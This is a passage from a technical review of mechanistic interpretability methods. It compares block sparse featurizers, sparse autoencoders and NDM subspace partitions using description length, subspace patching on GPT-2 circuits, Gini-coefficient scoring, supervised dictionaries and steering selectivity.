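One block then handles essentially every activation, and its outputs span exactly the feature's subspace.

For example, take a circle of radius 1 and λ = 0.1. If one block handles every point, the loss is lowest when the block shrinks the points by 10%. The reconstruction error is then 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. If two blocks divide the circle, each handling the points within 45 degrees of its own axis, the lowest possible total is 0.33. Without the penalty, both solutions could reconstruct the circle exactly, so the loss favors the correct one-block solution only because of the penalty.

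A researcher can easily meet some of these conditions by choosing large blocks and a small λ. But the same λ has to suit every feature, and rare features contribute little to the average error. If the circle above were present on fewer than 10% of activations, and the rest contained other features in perpendicular subspaces, the optimal solution with λ = 0.1 would leave the circle out completely.

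The even spread over a sphere is a more serious restriction, because it excludes many of the feature groups that NDM is meant to find. Suppose a group has two mutually exclusive features at right angles, each of strength 1 and present half the time. The group contributes 0.19 to the objective whether it has one two-dimensional block or two one-dimensional blocks, so the objective does not favor keeping it together.

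The least realistic condition is that activations contain only one feature. The paper does not cover superposed features, but it cites a guarantee for a different algorithm, which finds the active blocks one by one when their subspaces are already known and there is no noise. That algorithm always succeeds if fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) blocks are active, where μ is the largest cosine between directions in two different subspaces. For random three-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, μ is at least about 0.1, so the guarantee covers at most about five active blocks, while Fel and colleagues used up to 64. They also derive the BSF's objective from a probabilistic model, but their proof assumes known subspaces too, so it does not show that training finds them.

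Training may also miss the solution that minimizes the objective. In the planted test by Jerpelea and Ananthram, BSFs split features even with well-matched settings, although the objective in that test did not include the nuclear-norm penalty.

The same paper gives two reasons why ordinary SAEs tend to split multi-dimensional features. One is the penalty that many SAEs place on the sum of the latents' strengths. Suppose two latents lie along the axes of a plane and an input lies at (0.71, 0.71). Their strengths add up to about 1.4, while a single latent along the diagonal needs a strength of only about 1. Adding the diagonal latent therefore lowers the penalty, even though the first two can already reconstruct every point in the plane.

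The other reason is a limit on how many latents may be active. If only one is active at a time, halving the permitted error requires about twice as many latents for a circle and four times as many for a sphere. In a test with planted 16-dimensional features, reducing the number of active latents from 64 to 32 increased the number used to represent a feature from about 32 to 647.

Experiments on GPT-2 Small suggest that reconstruction quality can favor the wrong method. Replacing activations with the block method's reconstructions preserved 98.7% of the model's next-token performance, compared with 99.6 to 99.7% for three types of SAE. But the block method kept related concepts together better. In one test, a classifier had to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, from either one six-dimensional block or up to six SAE latents. It was right 86% of the time with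 the block and at most 69% with the latents.

### Description length

Description length is meant to reward both accuracy and simplicity. It is the total number of bits needed to send someone a large set of activations, to a fixed accuracy, using the recovered units as a code, and is usually given per activation. For each activation, you send which units are active and the value of each coordinate. You send the dictionary (the directions of all the units) only once. The best set of units is the one with the shortest code.

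Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, introduced this criterion for SAEs. If L₀ of D latents are active and each strength takes B bits, the code needs at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits

per activation, without the dictionary. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

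At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. By the formula, this code would take 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them.) The SAE has the shortest code of the three, but its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two are exact. The comparison also ignores the size of the dictionary, which would be impossibly large with one latent per sequence.

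Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different numbers of latents to the same reconstruction error, rounded the strengths as coarsely as that error allowed, and calculated the code lengths. The latents of the SAE with the shortest code looked like pen strokes. SAEs with fewer active latents learned whole digits, while SAEs with more active latents learned small dots. Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but nobody knows the correct features of these images, and Ayonrinde and colleagues don't guarantee that an SAE finds the "true" ones.

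For an orthogonal partition, description length is the same criterion as statistical independence. All the subspaces are always in use, so the code doesn't need to specify which ones are active. If each subspace has its own code, the total length is the sum of the subspaces' entropies, which differs from total correlation only by a constant. Description length is therefore not a separate check on NDM, and like total correlation, it can't be used to decide whether to divide a subspace further.

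### A worked example

For methods that switch units on and off, description length can distinguish between solutions that reconstruct equally well. Suppose a network has 256 circular features, each in its own two-dimensional subspace, and exactly one is active at a time. Each coordinate takes 6 bits to encode.

With one block per circle, naming the active block takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits and its two coordinates take 12, for a total of 20. An SAE might cover each circle with 16 latents, or 4,096 in all. Every point lies between two neighboring latents, so two active latents can rebuild it. There are about 8.4 million possible pairs, so naming the pair takes 23 bits. The two activations take another 12, for a total of 35. The table also shows what happens if a block method merges or splits the circles.

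| Recovered units | Bits for which are active | Bits for coordinates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 two-dimensional blocks, one per circle | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 128 four-dimensional blocks, two circles in each | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| 512 one-dimensional blocks, two per circle | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| 4,096 SAE latents, 16 per circle | 23 | 12 | 35 |

All four solutions rebuild the activations accurately, but the correct one has the shortest code.

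The correct blocks' advantage depends on the permitted error. With B bits per coordinate, the correct blocks need 8 + 2B bits and the merged ones need 7 + 4B. The difference is 11 bits when B = 6 and 1 bit when B = 1. When a coordinate takes less than half a bit on average, the merged blocks have the shorter code.

A looser error limit also helps the SAE. If an error of 1.5% of the circle's variance is acceptable, one active latent per point and 3 bits per number are enough. The SAE then needs 12 + 3 = 15 bits, compared with 8 + 6 = 14 for the correct blocks.

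The dictionary's size matters when it is spread over few activations. Suppose the space has 768 dimensions and each number in the dictionary takes 16 bits. The dictionary then takes about 6.3 million bits for the correct blocks and 50 million for the SAE. With a million activations, the totals rise to about 26 and 85 bits per activation. An SAE with only three latents per circle, the fewest that can cover it with positive strengths, would need about 40 bits. With a billion activations, the dictionary adds less than a tenth of a bit per activation in every case.

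The result also depends on how efficient the code is. The SAE's two active latents are always neighbors on the same circle, and there are only 4,096 such pairs, so a code that used this fact would name the pair in 12 bits instead of 23. Knowing the pair also narrows the point down to a sixteenth of the circle, which could save about 4 bits on the strengths. The total would then be about 20 bits, the same as for the correct blocks. The SAE's code is therefore longer because it ignores the relationships between the latents, not because the latents lack information.

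### Block size in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues used description length to compare BSF block sizes. They trained all three types of BSF on activations from the final layer of DINOv3, which has one activation for each patch of an image. The BSFs had between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks, with 1 to 32 dimensions per block and 8 to 64 active blocks, but they skipped the largest combinations. A BSF with one dimension per block is a kind of SAE.

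To decide how much error to permit, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and tested how well simple linear models could still use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation (labeling the regions of an image) hardly dropped until explained variance fell to about 80%. Depth estimation needed about 90% explained variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore focused on permitted errors of 20% and 10%, and also calculated results for 5% and 1%.

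Their code has four parts. With G blocks, k of them active, and a dictionary shared by N activations, the length per activation is

log₂ C(G, k) + L(coordinates) + L(residual) + L(dictionary) / N,

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from G. The residual is whatever the active blocks fail to rebuild. Including it allows a comparison at the same final accuracy, since a BSF with a poor reconstruction has to pay for the missing part.

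A coordinate with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits while its block is active, where δ is the permitted error per dimension. It takes half a bit if the variance equals δ and 2 bits if the variance is 15 times δ. The same formula gives the number of bits for the residual. With enough data, the dictionary adds little to the description length per activation. For 4,096 three-dimensional blocks and 100 million activations, it would add about 1.2 bits per activation.

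Much of the advantage of blocks is that they take fewer bits to identify the active units. Choosing 16 of 4,096 three-dimensional blocks takes about 148 bits, while choosing the same number of directions separately (48 of 12,288 latents) takes about 449. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual but have more coordinates to send, so the best block size balances the two.

At a permitted error of 20%, Grassmannian BSFs had a shorter code than one-dimensional units for every number of blocks and every number of active blocks. The code was shortest with two to four dimensions per block, and the best size decreased as the number of blocks grew. The Vanilla BSF did best with one to three dimensions, so one-dimensional units were sometimes as good as any. The Group Lasso BSF could use larger blocks but left a larger residual. Fel and colleagues warn that the differences near the minimum were small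 and that they tested only a few sizes. They consider the advantage of moderate blocks reliable, but not any exact block size.

There are two other reasons for caution. The comparison matched BSFs and one-dimensional units by number of units, not number of directions, so a BSF with three-dimensional blocks had three times as many directions as its competitor, and the dictionary term adds very little to the description length for them. The experiments with 32,768 blocks tested only block sizes up to four, so the smaller optimal block size for wide dictionaries is partly due to a narrower search.

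### How many dimensions a concept uses

A block might not use all its dimensions. To measure how many it uses, Fel and colleagues calculated the stable rank of its coordinates, which is their total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. Four coordinates with equal variance have a stable rank of 4. If the variances are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. The average stable rank leveled off near 3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues concluded that DINOv3's concepts are typically two- to four-dimensional.

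However, a block can have a low stable rank even if it varies in many dimensions. For example, a 16-dimensional block has a stable rank of about 3 if one direction is strong and the other 15 each have 13% of that direction's variance. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions. For 16-dimensional blocks, it was about 10 in the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs and about 3 in the Group Lasso BSF. The finding of two to four dimensions therefore depends on how much variance a direction must have to count.

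Fel and colleagues' analysis of InceptionV1, an older vision model, illustrates the problem using a better-understood concept, the orientation of a curve. Orientation is a single angle, but as they rotated a curve, the output of one 16-dimensional block traced loops in several planes. Three of these planes held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, so capturing 89% of it takes six dimensions, although the stable rank is only about 3.4. Noise can't explain the extra planes, because they held hundreds of times more variance than they did in a control with matched noise.

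You also can't tell from a block's rank whether it holds one concept. The blocks that merged three line segments in Jerpelea and Ananthram's planted data can have a rank of 3, although every feature in them is one-dimensional. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* compared ranks with planted dimensions and found a similar problem. Blocks matched to one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1, which the nuclear-norm penalty reduced only to 4.2. The average for eight-dimensional features was 7.9, close to the planted dimension.

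The result may not apply to language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity, applied directly, is a poor match for language.

### Whether the shortest code uses the network's variables

In theory, short codes should reflect the true structure of the activations, because no code is shorter on average than one based on the true probabilities of the data. If activations are sums of a few independent parts, a code built around those parts should therefore be close to the shortest possible. But this argument concerns how the activations are distributed, while an interpretability researcher usually wants to know which variables the network uses.

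When properties are correlated, the shortest code may not have a latent for each property the network uses. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two yes-or-no properties, A and B. An SAE can have one latent for each property, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". Suppose each property is present 10% of the time. If they are independent, the two-latent code takes 0.94 bits and the three-latent code takes 0.95. If both are present 8% of the time, the two-latent code still takes 0.94 bits, but the three-latent code takes only 0.69. The shorter code then has no latent for A itself, even if the network uses A and B for different purposes.

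The answer can also change with the type of code. If "bird" can be active only when "animal" is, a standard SAE would use separate latents for birds and for other animals. Suppose half of all inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds. Encoding the two latents separately takes 1.62 bits per input on average, while a code that first sends "animal" and then sends "bird" only when needed takes 1.5. Neither number depends on how the network uses the two properties.

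The accuracy limit creates another gap, because a variable with little variance adds almost nothing to the code length, even if the network's output depends heavily on it. Fel and colleagues set their limit using three tasks and the final layer, but a network may need finer distinctions in earlier layers. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention the alternative of limiting how much the model's own loss increases when reconstructions replace the activations. This would tie the permitted error to what the network uses, but the choice between equally accurate codes would still depend only on the activations.

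Testing description length on planted subspaces would show how much these problems matter, but none of these studies did so. Fel and colleagues had suitable data in their planted test, but scored it by R² and used description length only on DINOv3. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a related selection rule on similar data, which penalized each block for its dimensions, but it failed to match blocks to features of the right size. They were testing whether the rule could guide training, so its failure doesn't show whether the correct subspaces have the shortest code. The closest result is for single directions. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite earlier synthetic experiments by Bricken and colleagues in which a "bounce" in entropy marked dictionaries with the correct number of features.

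A direct test would take little compute because it requires no training. Researchers could calculate the code length for the planted subspaces and for merged, split and rotated versions of them, and repeat the calculation for several permitted errors and degrees of correlation. In the example with 256 circles, the correct blocks have a shorter code length than merged ones only if each coordinate takes more than half a bit, so a test at a single permitted error could be misleading.

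## Interventions on one subspace at a time

Interventions can show which variables a network uses, unlike independence, reconstruction error and description length, which depend only on the activations. Researchers change the contents of one subspace while the network is running and measure how the output changes. If a partition is correct, changing one variable should affect the output through one subspace, and patching any other subspace should do little.

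### Swapping the contents of a subspace

The usual intervention is subspace patching. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a name. Huang and Hahn proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on the original (clean) input and record the output.
2. Run it on the changed (corrupted) input and save the activation at the chosen layer and token.
3. Multiply the clean and corrupted activations by the rotation R.
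4. In the rotated clean activation, replace the coordinates of one subspace with the corrupted ones. Then rotate back with Rᵀ.
5. Run the rest of the network on the clean input from this patched activation, and compare the output with the one from step 1.

Suppose the rows of R are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and each of the two subspaces has one dimension. The clean activation (2.2, 4.6) becomes (5, 1) after rotation, and the corrupted activation (−4.6, −2.8) becomes (−5, 2). Patching the corrupted value into the first subspace of the clean activation gives (−5, 1), which rotates back to (−3.8, −3.4). Both original coordinates have changed, but the content of the second subspace is still 1.

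*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that other common forms of patching are special cases of subspace patching. For example, patching a single neuron means patching a subspace along one of the original axes.

Whole subspaces are easier to patch than SAE latents. Suppose the previous token is "John" in the clean input and "Mary" in the corrupted one. Patching the previous-token subspace replaces John with Mary. An SAE may have a separate latent for each name. Patching only the Mary latent would then leave the activation encoding both names as the previous token, and patching only the John latent would leave it encoding neither.

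The test assumes a one-to-one match between a variable and its subspace. Changing the variable should have an effect only through that subspace, which researchers can check by patching every subspace in turn. Patching the subspace should change only that variable, which they can check by measuring several variables after one patch. Huang and Hahn's tests on GPT-2 Small make only the first of these checks.

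### Five tests on known circuits

Huang and Hahn relied on two known circuits in GPT-2 Small to know which information to change. A circuit is a set of network components that together perform a task. The first circuit, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022, completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John, the repeated name, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object.

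In the circuit, some attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) copy each name in the first clause to the token after it. When John appears again, other heads use these copies to detect whether John was the first or second name. A third set of heads carries John's name and position to the last token, where the "name mover" heads use both to copy Mary instead of John.

Hanna and colleagues described the second circuit in 2023. In a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it makes the network favor numbers above 32. Attention heads copy the 32 to the last token, and later layers raise the probability of larger numbers.

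Huang and Hahn built five tests on these circuits:

1. Change which name comes before each of the two tokens that follow the names in the first clause (layer 4).
2. Change the subject's position, at the second mention of the subject (layer 6).
3. Change the subject's position, at the last token (layer 8).
4. Change the subject's name, at the last token (layer 8).
5. Change the starting year, at the last token (layer 9).

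For the first three tests, the corrupted prompt swaps the order of the names in the first clause. For the fourth, it swaps Mary and John throughout, which changes the subject's name but not its position. For the fifth, it changes the last two digits of the starting year to 01.

The effect of a patch depends on the layer where it is applied. In the first circuit, Huang and Hahn patched at points where the network had finished writing the information but had not started to use it. If they had patched the previous token one layer earlier, a head in layer 4 could have written the original name back. One layer later, some heads would already have read the information. A weak effect in the correct subspace is therefore unlikely to come from patching at the wrong layer. The two stages overlap in the greater-than circuit, where layers 8 and 9 start using the year before the copying is complete.

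In the first four tests, the effect is the drop in the logit difference, the network's score for Mary minus its score for John before it converts scores to probabilities. In the fifth, the effect is the drop in the total probability of years after the starting year. Each effect is an average over 1,000 prompts.

### The Gini coefficient

Each test produces one effect per subspace. Huang and Hahn summarize how concentrated these effects are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For S subspaces with effects Δ₁ to Δ_S,

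G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

G is 0 if all effects are equal, and (S − 1)/S if only one subspace has an effect.

In test 5, NDM's partition had 13 subspaces. Their effects, in percentage points, were 29.7, 5.4, 1.9, 1.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, for a total of 45.0. The absolute differences between all pairs, counting each pair in both orders, add up to 841.2, so G = 841.2 / (2 × 13 × 45.0) = 0.72. The largest effect is 66% of the total, and the second largest is 12%.

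Huang and Hahn looked at several lists like this one and judged a coefficient above 0.6 to be satisfactory. The effect is spread over quite a few subspaces when the coefficient is around 0.5, and they saw no significant concentration when it was below 0.3.

A partition can get a high coefficient just because its subspaces differ in size. Suppose it had one 757-dimensional subspace and eleven one-dimensional ones, and the information were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. The large subspace would have nearly all the effect, and G would be 0.90. Huang and Hahn therefore also divide each effect by the subspace's dimension before calculating G, which lowers the coefficient in this example to 0.

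Dividing by dimension creates another loophole, because a partition could score well by putting most of the variance, and with it many kinds of information, into a few small subspaces. So they calculate a third coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's total variance. A good partition should do well on all three coefficients.

The variant of NDM that splits the space repeatedly shows why it is useful to adjust for dimension and variance. On test 5, a 162-dimensional subspace had an effect of 40.7 points, and the variant's raw coefficient was 0.78, higher than standard NDM's. But its coefficients per dimension and per unit of variance were 0.55 and 0.47, lower than standard NDM's 0.67 and 0.78.

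We can also use the raw effects to estimate how merging and splitting subspaces change the three coefficients. The table below assumes that the year subspace is correct and that effects add when subspaces merge. In the second row, the year subspace merges with an unrelated subspace that also has 64 dimensions. In the third, it splits into two halves with equal effects and variances.

| Partition in test 5 | Raw | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Average |
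|---|---|---|---|---|
| As NDM returned it | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Year subspace merged with another | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Year subspace split in half | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The merger shows up in the two adjusted coefficients but not in the raw one. Splitting barely lowers the average, because it raises the coefficient per dimension. The suite is therefore better at penalizing merged subspaces than split ones.

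### NDM's scores and those of other methods

NDM's effects were most concentrated in the first test, where the top subspace lowered the logit difference by 3.60 and the next by only 0.03. Three of the 15 coefficients were below 0.6.

| Test | Raw | Per dimension | Per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous token | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2. Subject's position, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
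| 3. Subject's position, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 4. Subject's name | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5. Starting year | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Huang and Hahn compared NDM with five other partitions. One came from clusters of SAE latents. The other four had subspaces of the same sizes as NDM's, but used the original axes, a random rotation or principal components. Two of them used principal components, one assigning the directions of greatest variance to the smallest subspaces and the other to the largest. The table averages each coefficient over the five tests.

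| Partition | Raw | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clustered SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components, greatest variance in smallest subspaces | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Principal components, greatest variance in largest subspaces | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
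| Original axes | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

NDM clearly did better than principal components and random rotations. Its lead over the SAE clusters is less clear, because the raw coefficients are almost the same and the clusters did better on tests 3 and 4. The clusters' effects were about as concentrated as NDM's, but probably in larger subspaces, because the SAE partition had only seven to nine subspaces per layer, while NDM had 11 to 13.

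NDM's score of 0.71 is also somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn chose its settings using this same suite. The 24 combinations they tried scored between 0.52 and 0.71, with a median of 0.63. But they also reported the best of 13 SAE partitions, which scored between 0.31 and 0.56. Since 22 of the 24 NDM combinations scored above 0.56, selection alone doesn't explain NDM's lead. Choosing the settings on some tests and reporting the score on others would give a fairer estimate of NDM's performance.

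The score also depended on the text used for training. Huang and Hahn collected activations from the MiniPile dataset. When they switched to OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data, the best configuration's score dropped from 0.71 to 0.61. They suspect MiniPile's greater variety helps. If so, a partition may reflect the choice of text as well as the structure of the network.

### What the circuits leave untested

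The suite covers only a small part of each partition. The four layers had 47 NDM subspaces in total, and the five tests can identify the contents of at most five of them. To score well, the remaining subspaces only needed to have little effect. The Gini coefficient also doesn't depend on which subspace has the largest effect, so a subspace that held both the subject's name and its position could score well on tests 3 and 4.

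The circuits are human reconstructions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that circuits built from components such as attention heads are not unique, and that dividing a network into components does not cleanly separate its functions. This does less damage here because Huang and Hahn only need to know what information is present at a given token and layer, not whether the whole circuit is correct, and Wang and colleagues supported those claims with interventions. But if the circuit omits something that the network also uses, the test can't detect a subspace that holds it.

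Patching one subspace at a time can also miss effects that depend on several subspaces. If two subspaces each hold a copy of the year and the network needs only one, patching either one alone has no effect. Jerpelea and Ananthram had a related problem in vision models, where feature splitting meant they had to remove quite a few BSF blocks at once before they saw a causal effect.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much single patches can miss. Suppose two numbers, a and b, measure how far the contents of two places in the network are from their clean values. A polynomial of degree three in a and b has ten terms, three of which (ab, a²b and ab²) contain both numbers. If only one number changes at a time, the other stays at zero, so these three terms never affect the output. Single patches therefore can't detect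 30% of the terms. Kadu and colleagues prove that the same figure holds when the first place feeds the second through a linear connection, and that it rises to 71% with five places. By the same count, it is 91% for 11 subspaces, if one number is enough to describe each.

These percentages count possible interactions, which may be small in practice. Kadu and colleagues measured one in the indirect-object circuit, between a head that carries information about the subject and a name mover head that uses it. Changing the first head altered the effect of the second by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. They consider this result exploratory, and it concerns attention heads rather than subspaces. Patching pairs of subspaces would test directly for interactions in an NDM partition.

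### Memorized facts and facts from the prompt

No such detailed circuits are available for the larger models Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, so Huang and Hahn designed prompts for which two mechanisms lead to different answers. A prompt might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and end with an unfinished sentence about his prize. The model can complete the sentence by copying "Literature" from the prompt or by recalling "Physics" from memory.

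They used two kinds of corrupted prompt. One replaces both mentions of Planck with a made-up name, so the model can't recall facts about the person but can still copy. The other replaces only the first mention, which breaks the link to the false statement but leaves the memory of Planck intact. They tested 552 prizewinners in Qwen and 719 in Gemma. Since they didn't know where the mechanisms operate, they patched each subspace at every token.

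Without patching, Qwen gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace with the first kind of prompt raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace with the second kind did not change the rate of memorized answers. This subspace therefore seems to affect only the use of memorized facts, while a 64-dimensional subspace mainly affected the use of facts from the prompt. Gemma also had subspaces with a strong effect under one kind of corruption and almost none under the other. With random rotations, principal components and the original axes, the two effects tended to rise and fall together.

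This test goes further than the GPT-2 suite because it checks whether a subspace affects one mechanism but not another. However, Huang and Hahn conclude only that different subspaces mediate the two mechanisms, not that one stores memorized facts and the other stores facts from the prompt. A subspace might instead hold the person's name, which the model needs to look up a fact, or a signal that the name has occurred before. A correct partition could also contain subspaces that both mechanisms use. The two mechanisms might separate only in the middle layers, and Huang and Hahn chose one layer per model after preliminary tests. They also tried several NDM settings and reported the best, as they did for GPT-2.

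Tests like this need comparisons with subspaces of the same size, because patching a larger subspace tends to change the output more. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines a model whose accuracy rose from 18.9% to 41.1% through reinforcement learning. At nearly every layer, the researchers replaced the part of the trained model's activations in an eight-dimensional "think subspace" with the original model's values. This removed 75% of the improvement in accuracy. Patching eight principal components removed 22%, and patching eight random dimensions had almost no effect.

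### Subspaces that matter but are hard to read

Huang and Hahn also tried to work out what each subspace represents. They took an activation and searched about 1.2 million others for ones that pointed in nearly the same direction within the subspace. Then they read the corresponding texts and looked for something in common. For example, if the current token was "a" in all of them, the subspace probably held the current token.

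In layer 4, they found an interpretation for nine of the 11 subspaces. Five held information about the last few tokens, and the other four held the previous token, the position in the text, the topic and whether a word had been repeated. In layer 9, they could interpret nine of the 13.

These interpretations sometimes agreed with the patching results. The subspace with the largest effect in test 1 held the previous token in ordinary text too. A researcher who had seen only the greater-than prompts in test 5 might have called the subspace with the largest effect there a year subspace, but it also held whatever the network predicted would come next based on a repeated pattern earlier in the text.

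In layer 8, the two kinds of evidence didn't match. The subspace with the largest effect in test 3 had 32 dimensions and lowered the logit difference by 2.31, compared with 0.78 for the next largest. But it behaved much like a layer 4 subspace that Huang and Hahn couldn't interpret. Nearly all activations in it pointed in a similar direction but varied in length, becoming very long at the end-of-text marker. Huang and Hahn suggest that the subspace might hold a general signal not to attend to part of the text, such as the subject's position.

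The search method may cause part of the difficulty, because it compares directions and ignores lengths. If a subspace stores a variable mainly as a length along one direction, nearly every activation will look like a match, and the texts will have nothing obvious in common. The subspace's large variance at end-of-text markers may also explain why test 3 had a coefficient of only 0.38 per unit of variance, although the raw coefficient was 0.63.

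A partition shouldn't score lower just because people can't interpret some of its subspaces. An interpretable subspace also isn't necessarily important to the network, which might compute something interpretable and never use it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that what activates a feature doesn't establish what the feature causes.

### Supervised features as a partial answer key

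A known circuit shows which information is present, but not which directions hold it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used labels to estimate these directions. They described each indirect-object prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for one value, such as "the indirect object is Mary", is the average activation on prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts. Adding a prompt's three vectors to the overall average should then approximate the activation on that prompt.

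They tested this supervised dictionary before using it to judge other methods:

- Sufficiency: replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and check whether the network can still do the task.
- Necessity: remove the part that the dictionary explains and check whether performance falls as far as it does when every activation is replaced by the average.
- Editing: to change Mary to John, subtract Mary's vector, add John's, and check whether the network predicts the same next token as it does with the activation from a prompt that really contains John.

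The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, so Makelov and colleagues used it as a standard for SAEs. Ordinary SAEs trained on prompts from this task had good reconstructions by the first two tests but were much worse at editing, so good reconstruction was not enough for precise control. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the dictionary. SAEs trained on general text did worse than those trained on the task.

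An edit can also produce the right answer when the SAE hasn't separated the attributes. An SAE could have one latent for every combination of the three attributes, about 100,000 in all, and swapping one latent for another would then rewrite the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. A merged subspace gets a high raw Gini coefficient for a similar reason.

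Researchers could compare supervised vectors with an unsupervised partition. The attribute for which name comes first has two values, so its vectors lie along one line. If a 32-dimensional NDM subspace contained nearly all of that line, this would be strong evidence that the partition keeps the attribute in one subspace. A random subspace of that size would contain only 4% of the line on average. The result would provide little evidence about the other 31 dimensions. The comparison would also need supervised vectors for the residual stream, but Makelov and colleagues calculated theirs for the inputs and outputs of attention heads.

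The answer key is partial because people choose the attributes. Makelov and colleagues took their attributes from the known circuit and found that other choices were no better, but a network might use variables that nobody thought to label. Their prompts also follow fixed templates. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) finds the relevant places in a network automatically. It estimates how much each connection between components affects the output when one attribute changes, then computes supervised vectors where the effect is largest. Venhoff and colleagues used this method on new tasks and on models up to Gemma-2-2B, but someone still has to define the attributes.

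### Separate features that can't be steered separately

Even if a method assigns each concept its own features, changing one concept may affect others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject area they controlled. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By standard correlational measures, the features looked well separated because most were sensitive to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features.

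Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by setting one feature to five times its highest normal value. They used classifiers on the final layer to measure how strongly each concept was present. Their selectivity score is

selectivity = |change in the intended concept| / sum of |changes in the other concepts|.

If the intended concept changes by 2 and three others change by 1, 0.5 and 0.5, selectivity is 1. When the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training data, average selectivity was 0.25 to 0.33, so the unintended changes added up to about three to four times the intended one. That total covers several concepts, so each unintended change was usually smaller than the intended one. The most selective features scored between about 0.7 and 1.2.

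Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.93 to 1.00. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features act on separate subspaces but are not independent in what they do. The second claim is better supported than the first, because if the final layer responds roughly linearly, any two changes will add up, even if they lie along the same direction.

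Poor selectivity doesn't prove that a subspace is wrong either. A network might store sentiment and subject area separately, then use sentiment in a later layer to predict which subject area is likely. Changing the first would then properly affect the second. Setting a feature to five times its highest value may also push the network outside its normal range. Subspace patching is gentler in this respect, because it inserts values that occurred on a real input, although the combination with the other subspaces may still be new. (A patch can also work through a pathway that the network normally leaves unused.)

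Each concept was spread over many features, so larger units might give better control. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compared three-dimensional BSF blocks with SAE latents in a model that controls a robot arm. The goal was to make the robot reach for a different object than the one in its instructions. An automatic search looked for the smallest set of features that did this, and the researchers then tested that set on new scenes. Recovery is the share of ordinary activation patching's effect that the selected features reproduced.

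| What the intervention changed | BSF blocks needed | Recovery | SAE latents needed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the object's name | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Visual appearance | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| Location | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 | 98% |

The BSF needed fewer units in two of three cases. But each block has three dimensions, so it changed more directions in all three cases: about 6 instead of 3.5, 61 instead of 36, and 3 instead of 1. The table also doesn't show whether the edits changed anything besides the target. A small number of blocks is convenient for steering but is weak evidence that each block matches one of the model's variables.

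## Interventions that succeed on the wrong subspace

A subspace patch can change a network's output even if the network never uses that subspace on normal inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens and reports an example in GPT-2 Small. If such cases are common, a strong patching effect is poor evidence that a subspace is correct. Huang and Hahn gave three reasons why this problem should not affect NDM.

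### Patching along a diagonal

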